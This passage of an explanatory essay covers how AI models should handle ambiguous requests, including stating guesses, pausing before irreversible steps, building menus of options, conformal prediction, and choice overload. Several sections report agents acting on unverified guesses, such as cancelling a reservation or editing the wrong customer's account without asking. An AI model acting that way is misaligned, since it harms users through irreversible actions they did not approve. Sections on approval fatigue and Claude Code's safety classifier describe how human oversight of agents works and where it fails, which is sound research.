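Other mistakes are hard to notice even for a user who checks. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed details such as the time period or the precise technical term from research questions, then graded the agents' reports against the original questions. The reports answered those questions less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before. A user who checks the sources will find that they support the claims, and may have to read most of the report to realise that it answers a different question.

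When the agents recognised that something was missing, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, their reports lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, so stating an assumption probably didn't cause the greater loss. The reports were also graded before any user could correct the assumption, and letting the user correct it is the main reason for stating one.

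### How to make a guess easy to correct

Before guessing, the assistant should check whether the answer is already available, for example in the user's calendar or files, or earlier in the conversation. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that agents sometimes silently adopt one reading of the requirements and sometimes ask questions that the requirements already answer.

Looking things up helps only if the results show that the request is ambiguous. In the reservation test, when the search reported two reservations, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second and never cancelled either one without asking. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the shop's lookup tool returned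 the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without raising any doubt. Zhao and colleagues then built a lookup that required the user's street before it returned an account. With simulated users who knew their street, this prevented the error, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and zip code.

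If a guess is still necessary, the assistant should state it where the user will see it. For example, "I booked the cheapest flight, which leaves at 9 p.m." belongs in the first line of the confirmation, above the baggage rules. This is harder when the work contains many guesses. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined code that language models wrote for 180 ambiguous requests and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task. In one case, a model asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target returned their positions in the list instead of the numbers themselves. Such code can pass its tests and still not do what the developer wanted.

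Wu's tool lists the assumptions beside the code, so the developer can confirm or change each one. But it can't list them all reliably. The best setup using openly available models had an F1 score of 0.66 for naming the same design decisions as a reference list. A long list also takes time to read, so the assistant should lead with the guesses that would do the most damage if wrong.

While the assistant waits for a reply, it can do the work that every reading of the request requires. For the flight, it can fill in the passenger's details and check that their passport is valid, because both are necessary whichever ticket the user wants. OpenAI's advice to ask and start work at the same time is safest when the assistant starts with this work.

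The assistant can go further by preparing a draft that is easy to discard, such as an unsent email, a held fare, or code changes on a separate copy of the project. A draft also makes mistakes easier to spot, since many people will notice a wrong date in a finished invitation but wouldn't have thought to specify the right one. Revising a draft can be hard, though. When a developer changes one assumption, Wu's tool rewrites only the code that depends on it. This changed less code than the alternatives, but the tool needed to better handle edits that affect other parts of the program.

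When the assistant has several questions, it can group them so that it interrupts the user only once. But a long questionnaire is tiring, and some of its questions will turn out not to matter. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell their coding agents to keep each message to one decision, with closely related questions together, and to suggest reasonable options where useful. They also tell the agents not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project.

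Finally, the assistant should pause before any step that it can't reverse. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with such steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a sample of nearly a million agent actions, of which only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a task with 250 actions would contain two on average, so pausing for each would be tolerable. Claude Opus 5.5 did this well in one of the reservation runs. It listed both of Sophia Silva's bookings with their routes, dates and fares, explained that it hadn't cancelled anything because cancelling was final, and asked which one she meant.

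### When to ask during a long task

In a long task, an early guess affects everything the agent builds on it, and there are more guesses to get wrong. If a task depends on five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes over the course of a task. The researchers took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, based on how many actions the task took with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so their skill at noticing gaps didn't affect the results. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real software.

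| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Data source, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

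On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it at 70% didn't help. On the software repair tasks, a late answer was still much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code after a correction. A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so difficult that timing made little visible difference.

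The detailed results from Gulati and colleagues suggest that an agent should confirm the goal before it does much work. They don't support the more general claim in the paper's summary that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. That holds for a few groups of tasks, such as those on MCP-Atlas with a missing data source, but in the software repairs even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none for every type of missing information. Each row of the table also rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the small ups and downs mean little.

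The models in the study, which newer ones have since replaced, didn't do this when they were free to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions of the simulated company's tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The timing of questions also made a large difference when Li and colleagues had agents build software from scratch. Their 100 tasks were based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and another language model played the client. The agent either finished asking questions before it wrote any code or could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of the tasks when it asked first, 26% when it alternated, and 6% with no questions. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39%, 13%, and 5%.

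More freedom to ask made the agents worse, which is odd because an agent that can ask throughout can also ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had already abandoned with the current requirements. The agents that alternated between asking and working also did worse when quizzed about what the client wanted, which supports this explanation. Luna and Flash were the cheapest of the nine models in the main comparison, and stronger models might cope better. For now, the result suggests that agents should not mix questions with work that depends on the answers unless they keep careful track of what has changed.

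Asking early can stall the work if the user isn't there to reply. Suppose an agent asks a question ten minutes into a job and the user is in a meeting for the next three hours. If the agent waits, it loses three hours. If it continues on a guess that is 80% likely to be right, and has to discard the work if the guess is wrong, it loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours on average. Continuing is better as long as the work is reversible and the question is still at the top of the screen when the user returns. If the next step is to delete a database, the agent should wait or find something else to do.

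### Why Claude Code stops

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic used Claude to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work, based on 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other common reasons were to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), request passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before an action (11%).

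Claude Code therefore stopped to offer options far more often than to clear up a vague request. Even a clear request can lead to a choice nobody foresaw. For example, a developer who asks for a faster search page may not know until the agent has read the code that the options are a new database index or a cache that sometimes shows old results.

Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This fits the value-of-information calculation if complex tasks involve more uncertainty and more wasted work after a wrong guess. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the pattern. Claude did the classification, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying sessions by hand because of privacy rules.

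Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, again with Claude as the classifier. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to build it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, so a wrong guess could affect several actions before the user had another chance to comment.

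Novices also recovered from trouble less often than experts. In sessions that hit a problem such as a failed test or an unhappy user, users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for the other groups. The comparison adjusted for the type and estimated value of the task, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. Still, an assistant probably shouldn't count on a novice to catch a mistaken assumption about database design, even if it states the assumption clearly. It would do better to explain what the assumption means for the finished product.

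### Approvals that users stop reading

An assistant's pauses can become useless if it pauses too often. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more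 prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. But neither point easily explains why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts.

People who review finished code may follow a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The agents may have improved during that time, which would make it sensible to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on comments.

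Vague permission prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. That would help people save their attention for the approvals that matter most.

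Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Some users had already moved away from approving each step. In the February study, people with long experience of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in instead.

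A classifier can recognise a dangerous command, but it can't determine which of two safe tickets the user would prefer. Users seem attentive when an agent asks about something closer to their own preferences. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans presumably contain more to disagree with, so attention can't explain the whole gap. But a developer who must click through fifty routine commands before seeing the plan will have less attention left for it.

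## Choosing which options to include

An assistant has to choose the few options on a menu from what may be hundreds. If it scores each option by how well that option would serve the user on average and lists the highest scorers, the menu may contain nothing for some users, because options with similar scores often suit the same people.

### Why the highest-scoring options make a poor menu

Suppose a user asks for a bar near the office. There is a 60% chance they want a lively night out (type 1) and a 40% chance they want to talk (type 2). Bars A and B have live music, though B is slightly quieter, and bar C has none. The assistant estimates how much each type of user would value each bar.

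| What the assistant offers | Type 1 (0.6) | Type 2 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B alone | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| C alone | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Menu of A and B | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Menu of A and C | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

The last column for the two menus is their menu value, which is the expected worth to the user of the option they would pick. For each type of user θ, the assistant finds the best option on the menu S, then averages the results using its beliefs b(θ):

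MV(S) = Σ b(θ) × (the highest U(θ, a) among the options a in S)

If the assistant could suggest only one bar, it should suggest A, with B a close second. Listing both A and B is only slightly better than suggesting A alone, since a user who wants to talk would be unhappy in either. Replacing B with C raises the menu value from 7.2 to 9.6, even though C has by far the lowest score of the three.

The same thing happens with the flight to London. The expected utility of buying a ticket without asking was 20 for the cheapest, 10 for the flexible one and −40 for the earliest. A menu of the two highest scorers, cheapest and flexible, has an expected utility of 70, compared with 80 for a menu of the cheapest and earliest. The earliest ticket scored badly on its own because most users don't want it, but they can ignore it on a menu.

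### Building a menu one option at a time

A simple way to build a better menu is to start with the best single option, then repeatedly add whichever option raises the menu value most. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. For the bars, it starts with A. Adding B would then raise the menu value by 0.4, and adding C would raise it by 2.8, so it adds C.

An option adds less value as the menu grows, because it helps only the users who prefer it to everything already listed, and a longer list leaves fewer of them. For example, Bar B is worth 6.6 on its own, but it adds only 0.4 to a menu that already has A and nothing to a menu of A and C.

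Diminishing gains also limit how far a greedy menu can fall short of the best one. If users always pick their favourite and no option has a negative value, a greedy menu of two options is worth at least 75% of the best possible pair. The guarantee falls to about 70% for three options and never drops below 63%. The method is also fast. To choose three flights from 500, it evaluates 1,497 menus, while checking every trio would require evaluating about 20.7 million.

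Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, applied this guarantee to menus of recommendations. Their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), includes an example where the greedy method misses the best pair. A shop has four laptops. One has a very fast processor and poor battery life, one has the reverse, and two are moderate on both. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. A moderate laptop is the best single suggestion, scoring 0.55, so the greedy method starts with one and ends up with a pair that scores 0.8. The two extreme laptops together score 1.0, because every customer gets exactly what they want. The two laptops with the highest individual scores are both moderate,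 and together they score only 0.6.

Viappiani and Boutilier also describe a way to improve an existing menu. For each option, the assistant works out which users would pick it, then replaces that option with whatever suits those users best. With the two moderate laptops, the video editors would pick the slightly faster one, so the assistant replaces it with the fastest laptop. The travellers would pick the other, so the assistant replaces it with the laptop with the longest battery life. A single round turns the worst pair into the best one. It would also turn a menu of bars A and B into A and C. If users always pick their favourite, a round of replacements never lowers the menu value, though the process can stop before reaching the best menu.

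*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also uses the greedy method to build sets of suggestions for people who want to reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan.

### Why the best menu is also the best question

An assistant can also learn about a user's preferences from the option they pick. If they choose the slightly faster laptop, the assistant can infer that they care about speed and offer an even faster one. So it might seem that the assistant has to choose between showing the options most likely to please the user and showing those that would reveal the most about their preferences.

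Viappiani and Boutilier proved that there is no such trade-off when users always pick their favourite. Among menus of a given length, the one with the highest menu value also has the highest value of information. When the assistant uses a menu as a question, it has a best follow-up recommendation for each possible answer. The proof's replacement step puts those recommendations on the menu instead of the original options. The user can then choose among them directly, which is at least as good as having the assistant choose one based on the user's answer to the original question. So for every question there is a menu at least as valuable.

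The argument also applies to multiple-choice questions about preferences. In the flight example, asking "Do you need to be in London by lunchtime?" led the assistant to buy either the earliest ticket or the cheapest one, with an expected value of 80. A menu of those two tickets has the same expected value and also lets the user see the prices.

The proof covers a single question with a fixed number of answers. Like the earlier calculation, it therefore leaves out open questions and questions that are useful only when combined with others. It also treats preferences as settled, though Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often form them while choosing.

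Real users make mistakes, and the result depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose first that each wrong option has the same small chance of being picked, perhaps by a mistaken tap. The best menu is still the best question to ask, but a longer menu can now be worse. If that chance is 5%, the menu of bars A and C is worth 9.19, and adding B lowers it to 9.04 because B gives users another chance to pick wrongly.

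If users are more likely to confuse options that they value almost equally, the best menu may not be the best question. The loss from using it as the question is limited, though, because most of their mistakes matter little. For a menu of two, that loss is at most a gap in value so small that users would misjudge it 43% of the time. But Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with very unreliable users in which the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about have no option in common.

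Listing the assistant's three highest-scoring guesses would be best if users picked from the menu at random. It may not be best for users who read the options before choosing.

### Menus with a guaranteed chance of including the right option

The menu-value calculation requires an estimate of how much each kind of user would value each option. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, doesn't require these estimates. It turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

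Suppose a travel company has records of 99 past requests and knows which ticket each user wanted. It looks up the probability its model gave to the right ticket for each request and ranks these from highest to lowest. To include the right ticket 90% of the time, it uses the 90th probability, say 0.15, as a cut-off. For a new request, the assistant lists every ticket with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gave the cheapest ticket 0.6, the earliest 0.3 and the flexible one 0.1, the assistant would show the first two. If the model gave the cheapest ticket 0.9, the list would contain only that ticket, and the assistant could book it without asking.

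This works because a new request from the same mix of users is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places the options include the right ticket.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The robot's language model writes four possible next steps. The system, KnowNo, adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and has the model assign a probability to each. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

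Ren and colleagues tested a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. They set a success target of 75%. The robot completed 74% of trials when it could ask for help, which it did at 58% of steps, and 38% when it never asked. A simpler method, which listed options until their stated probabilities added up to a target, succeeded about as often but asked at 72% of steps.

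The language models in that study are now very old, but one of their failures is still instructive. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E whatever they contained. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still planned correctly as often as guaranteed, but in the kitchen tasks it had to ask for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without that bias. Poor confidence scores make the menus longer and the interruptions more frequent, but the guarantee still holds.

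Later researchers have extended the approach. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model in a robot planner that builds its sets in the same way. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot that can answer a question or ask for a clearer version of it. The chatbot keeps asking until an ambiguity score falls far enough, and calibration ensures, with a chosen probability, that it has asked enough. Raising that probability makes the chatbot ask more questions.

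Open-ended requests are harder because there is no fixed list of answers to score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that generates answers one after another and uses past data to decide when to stop and which to keep. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) follows earlier work in grouping answers that mean the same thing before building the set. A travel assistant would also need to group similar flights. If ten almost identical evening flights split a probability of 0.6 evenly, each gets 0.06, and a cut-off of 0.15 would remove all of them.

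### What the guarantee leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guarantee holds on average, not for each request. Suppose nine-tenths of an assistant's requests are simple bookings and the rest involve visas. The assistant could include the right option in 95% of the bookings and only 45% of the visa cases, and still meet a 90% target overall. People with visa problems would see the same kind of menu as everyone else and couldn't tell that it was less reliable.

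The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the old ones. A cut-off based on business travellers in February may not suit families in August. A conformal set doesn't show which of its options is most likely to be right, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so the user has to find their own way of choosing.

More importantly for an assistant, the method counts leaving out the only refundable ticket as the same kind of error as leaving out a slightly nicer seat. A set with one option also doesn't mean that acting is safe. By the earlier calculation, an assistant should be 95% confident before it buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, and an overall target of 90% doesn't provide that confidence. A developer could raise the target, but the assistant would then show longer menus for trivial requests too.

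A set of options can meet its coverage target without being useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with several experts' diagnoses of the same cell images. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

Finally, a user may not pick the right option even when it is included. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person helping the robot always answered correctly.

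### Whether these sets help people decide

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 450 people. Each participant had one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photo shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more confident. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer equally often.

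Participants given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than those given the model's top three answers. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and often contained a single answer when the model's confidence was high. People weren't consistently faster, perhaps because reading the set took time.

However, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help on two of the three tasks, so if accuracy were all that mattered, it should have answered those by itself. On the emotion task, for example, the model's first answer was right 67% of the time, while participants who saw conformal sets were right 59% of the time.

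Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that when the images were easy, conformal sets were no better than showing one answer or a fixed number of answers, and sometimes worse. Conformal sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data.

The best evidence for narrowing people's choices comes from a wildfire game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people chose which burning tile to put out next. An AI agent scored the tiles, and the game let players click only on those that scored close enough to the best one. The researchers chose this cutoff by testing what worked best for players, rather than using conformal prediction. People with narrowed choices did about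 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent.

Those players couldn't choose anything outside the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) defends this kind of restriction, arguing that people who can choose outside the set need to know when to do so. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes research on the opposite concern, that forcing people to choose from a machine's set can make their decisions worse. The restriction makes most sense in tasks like the wildfire game, where the score is objective and the AI does better than most people. Someone choosing their own flight is the authority on what they want, so an assistant has little reason to stop them from rejecting the whole list.

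### Why language models write near-duplicates

All of these methods need a varied pool of options. An airline's website provides one, but for a speech, a logo or a plan, the language model has to generate the options itself, and it may generate the same option several times.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the problem of similar responses from language models well known. In its most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper reports that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When a single model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 for 79% of prompts, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

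Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the rest contained many different ideas, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Two texts can also score above 0.8 for similarity while expressing different ideas, as 20–32% of the pairs they checked did. The original paper found 61% of pairs above that level, so some repetition remains. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

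If an assistant has an 80% chance of using a river each time it writes a metaphor, three separate attempts have about a 51% chance of producing three rivers. That gives little choice to someone who wants three metaphors to choose from, even if people would be just as repetitive.

Repetition among the options seems to come partly from the way developers train models on human ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the repetition to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. It describes a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which researchers proposed in 2025. The user or developer asks for several responses at once, each with a probability, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", and then draws from that list at random.

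An assistant may get much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling just by writing its options together instead of one at a time, without giving each one a probability. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling, on questions with many answers, with a plain request for all of them. When GPT-4o and a small Llama model could give up to ten answers, the plain request covered about 48% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered about 44%. Both models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

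The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. Although the models were asked for one metaphor, 132 of the 750 responses offered several, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, which may simply have been more inventive. But a list also calls for variety, so a model that has just written "river" is likely to write something else next.

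Asking for originality helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. The responses became less similar, and among those with one clear idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

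Developers can also train models to give more varied answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers, each of which produces a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) lets a developer adjust how varied the output is, and kept a model's solutions to mathematics and coding problems from becoming more alike during further training.

Options also need to differ in ways that matter to the user. If three speeches open with a joke about a dog, a cat and a parrot respectively, the variety doesn't help someone who wanted a serious speech. The replacement step that Viappiani and Boutilier describe suggests a better approach, in which the assistant first lists a few different things the user might want, such as a funny speech, a moving one or a very short one, and then writes the best option for each. None of these studies tested this approach on real menus, but it is meant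 to produce a high menu value.

### What a usable menu looks like

A menu should contain options that differ in something the user cares about, state the difference, and include a way to reject them all. This menu for the London flight does none of those things:

- Option 1: Flight 218, Terminal 2, $90
- Option 2: Flight 340, Terminal 3, $92
- Option 3: Flight 226, Terminal 2, $95

All three options are non-refundable flights that leave at around nine in the evening, but the user can't tell that from the list. Someone who wants the cheapest ticket will be happy with any of them, and everyone else will get a bad one. The menu value is about 20, the same as buying the cheapest ticket without asking, but the user also has to read the list.

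A better menu would be:

- Cheapest: $90, leaves at 9 p.m., no changes or refunds
- Earliest: $140, leaves at 7 a.m., no changes or refunds
- Flexible: $260, leaves at noon, can be changed or refunded
- None of these: tell me what doesn't work, such as the day, the airport or the price

This menu of three tickets has a value of 100 if the assistant is right about what users might want. Each label gives the reason someone would choose that ticket, and each line lists the same kinds of facts, so the user can see that leaving early costs $50 more and flexibility costs $170 more.

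Adding "none of these" would make even the bad menu worth about 60, if rejecting the list counts as 0 because the user has no flight yet but hasn't lost any money. KnowNo included an option for an unlisted action only when the language model gave that option a high enough probability. An assistant should always include it, because a model that has left out what the user wants may also assign a low probability to having left anything out.

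The assistant should also invite the user to explain a rejection. If the user says "I need to fly from the other airport", the assistant can run a new search, but from a bare "none of these" it learns only that its three guesses were wrong. If the user rejects the list without explaining, the assistant should look for tickets that differ in some new way or ask an open question, rather than just offer the next three from the same results.

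## How many options to show

The London menu lists three tickets. Adding a fourth would give every user more to read, and a long list may cause choice overload, in which having too many options leads people to make a worse decision, feel less satisfied or make no decision at all. Psychologists have run experiments on choice overload for more than 25 years and still disagree about how common it is.

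### The jam study and later attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment is in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000) by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store and displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one, and everyone who stopped got a $1 coupon for the brand. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the larger one. Out of every 100 passers-by, then, about 12 bought jam when 6 were displayed and 2 when 24 were.

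Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those who saw 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those who saw 6.

Other researchers struggled to get the same results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a repeat of the jam study in an upscale German supermarket that found no harm from the larger display, and similar attempts with chocolates and jelly beans that also failed to reproduce the effect. The paper then combines 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. It expresses each effect as the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread between individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 on this measure small and 0.8 large. The jam study had an effect of 0.77, but the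 average across all the comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, mostly because a few experiments had large effects in one direction or the other. Journal articles also reported somewhat more overload than unpublished work. Other psychologists later looked only at the experiments in which more choice had seemed harmful and corrected for publication bias. Their best estimate of the harm was close to zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

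Extra options can have drawbacks even when their average effect is near zero. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that people should buy more often from a larger selection, because it is more likely to contain something they want. Suppose 30% of shoppers would find a jam worth buying among 6. More than 30% should find one among 24, unless the extra jams are near-duplicates. If 30% buy from both displays, the larger one has probably put some people off. The usual test detects overload only when purchases fall, so it misses cases where the benefits and drawbacks cancel out.

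*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results covering 7,202 people and did find an overall effect once it took the circumstances into account. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted or mainly wanted to save effort. This conflicts with the earlier average less than it seems to. Researchers often design an experiment with one condition meant to produce overload and another meant to reverse it, so an average across the two doesn't describe either condition.

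Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, reused most of that data to examine how much the results varied. They proposed that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and that the peak comes earlier for some people and tasks than for others, so experiments near the peak should disagree most. They found the most disagreement when the average size of the small and large sets was 10 to 12 options. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't make 10 to 12 the right number to show. The pattern may also partly reflect which experiments researchers chose to run. For example, one experiment designed to reverse the effect compared 4 chocolates with 16, which average 10.

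### Evidence on very short lists

Most of these experiments compared about 6 options with 24 or more, so they are weak evidence on whether an assistant should show three or five. In the most relevant experiment on that question, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the number of products recommended to 1.6 million shoppers on the Chinese platform Alibaba (*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*). According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, when a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, an automated message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones.

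Purchases were highest when shoppers saw two products and fell when they saw three or four. About 64% of the drop came from shoppers who never clicked on any of the products. The drop was larger for expensive items and on weekdays, and smaller for clothing.

An assistant shouldn't take two options as a general limit from this experiment. These shoppers hadn't asked for recommendations, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a flight expects to read the reply. The experiment also measured sales, and a shopper who ignored the message may be happy not to have bought anything. Still, it shows that even a third option can put people off before they have compared any of them.

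The response per option can also shrink for reasons other than overload. In *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), showing ten related articles instead of one only doubled the number of clicks. The researchers suggest that users quickly felt overloaded, but the first article was presumably the best match, so the other nine would have added less even without overload.

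This research doesn't establish a universal maximum number of options. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis, the size of the larger set didn't reliably predict how much overload researchers found. Zhang and Xu re-examined an online experiment in which 611 people chose a chocolate from 12 to 72 options. Average satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50 options, though the original researchers had concluded that the number probably made little difference. Having too few options may be the more common complaint. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a six-country survey in which participants reported too little choice more often than too much.

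### When an assistant should show fewer

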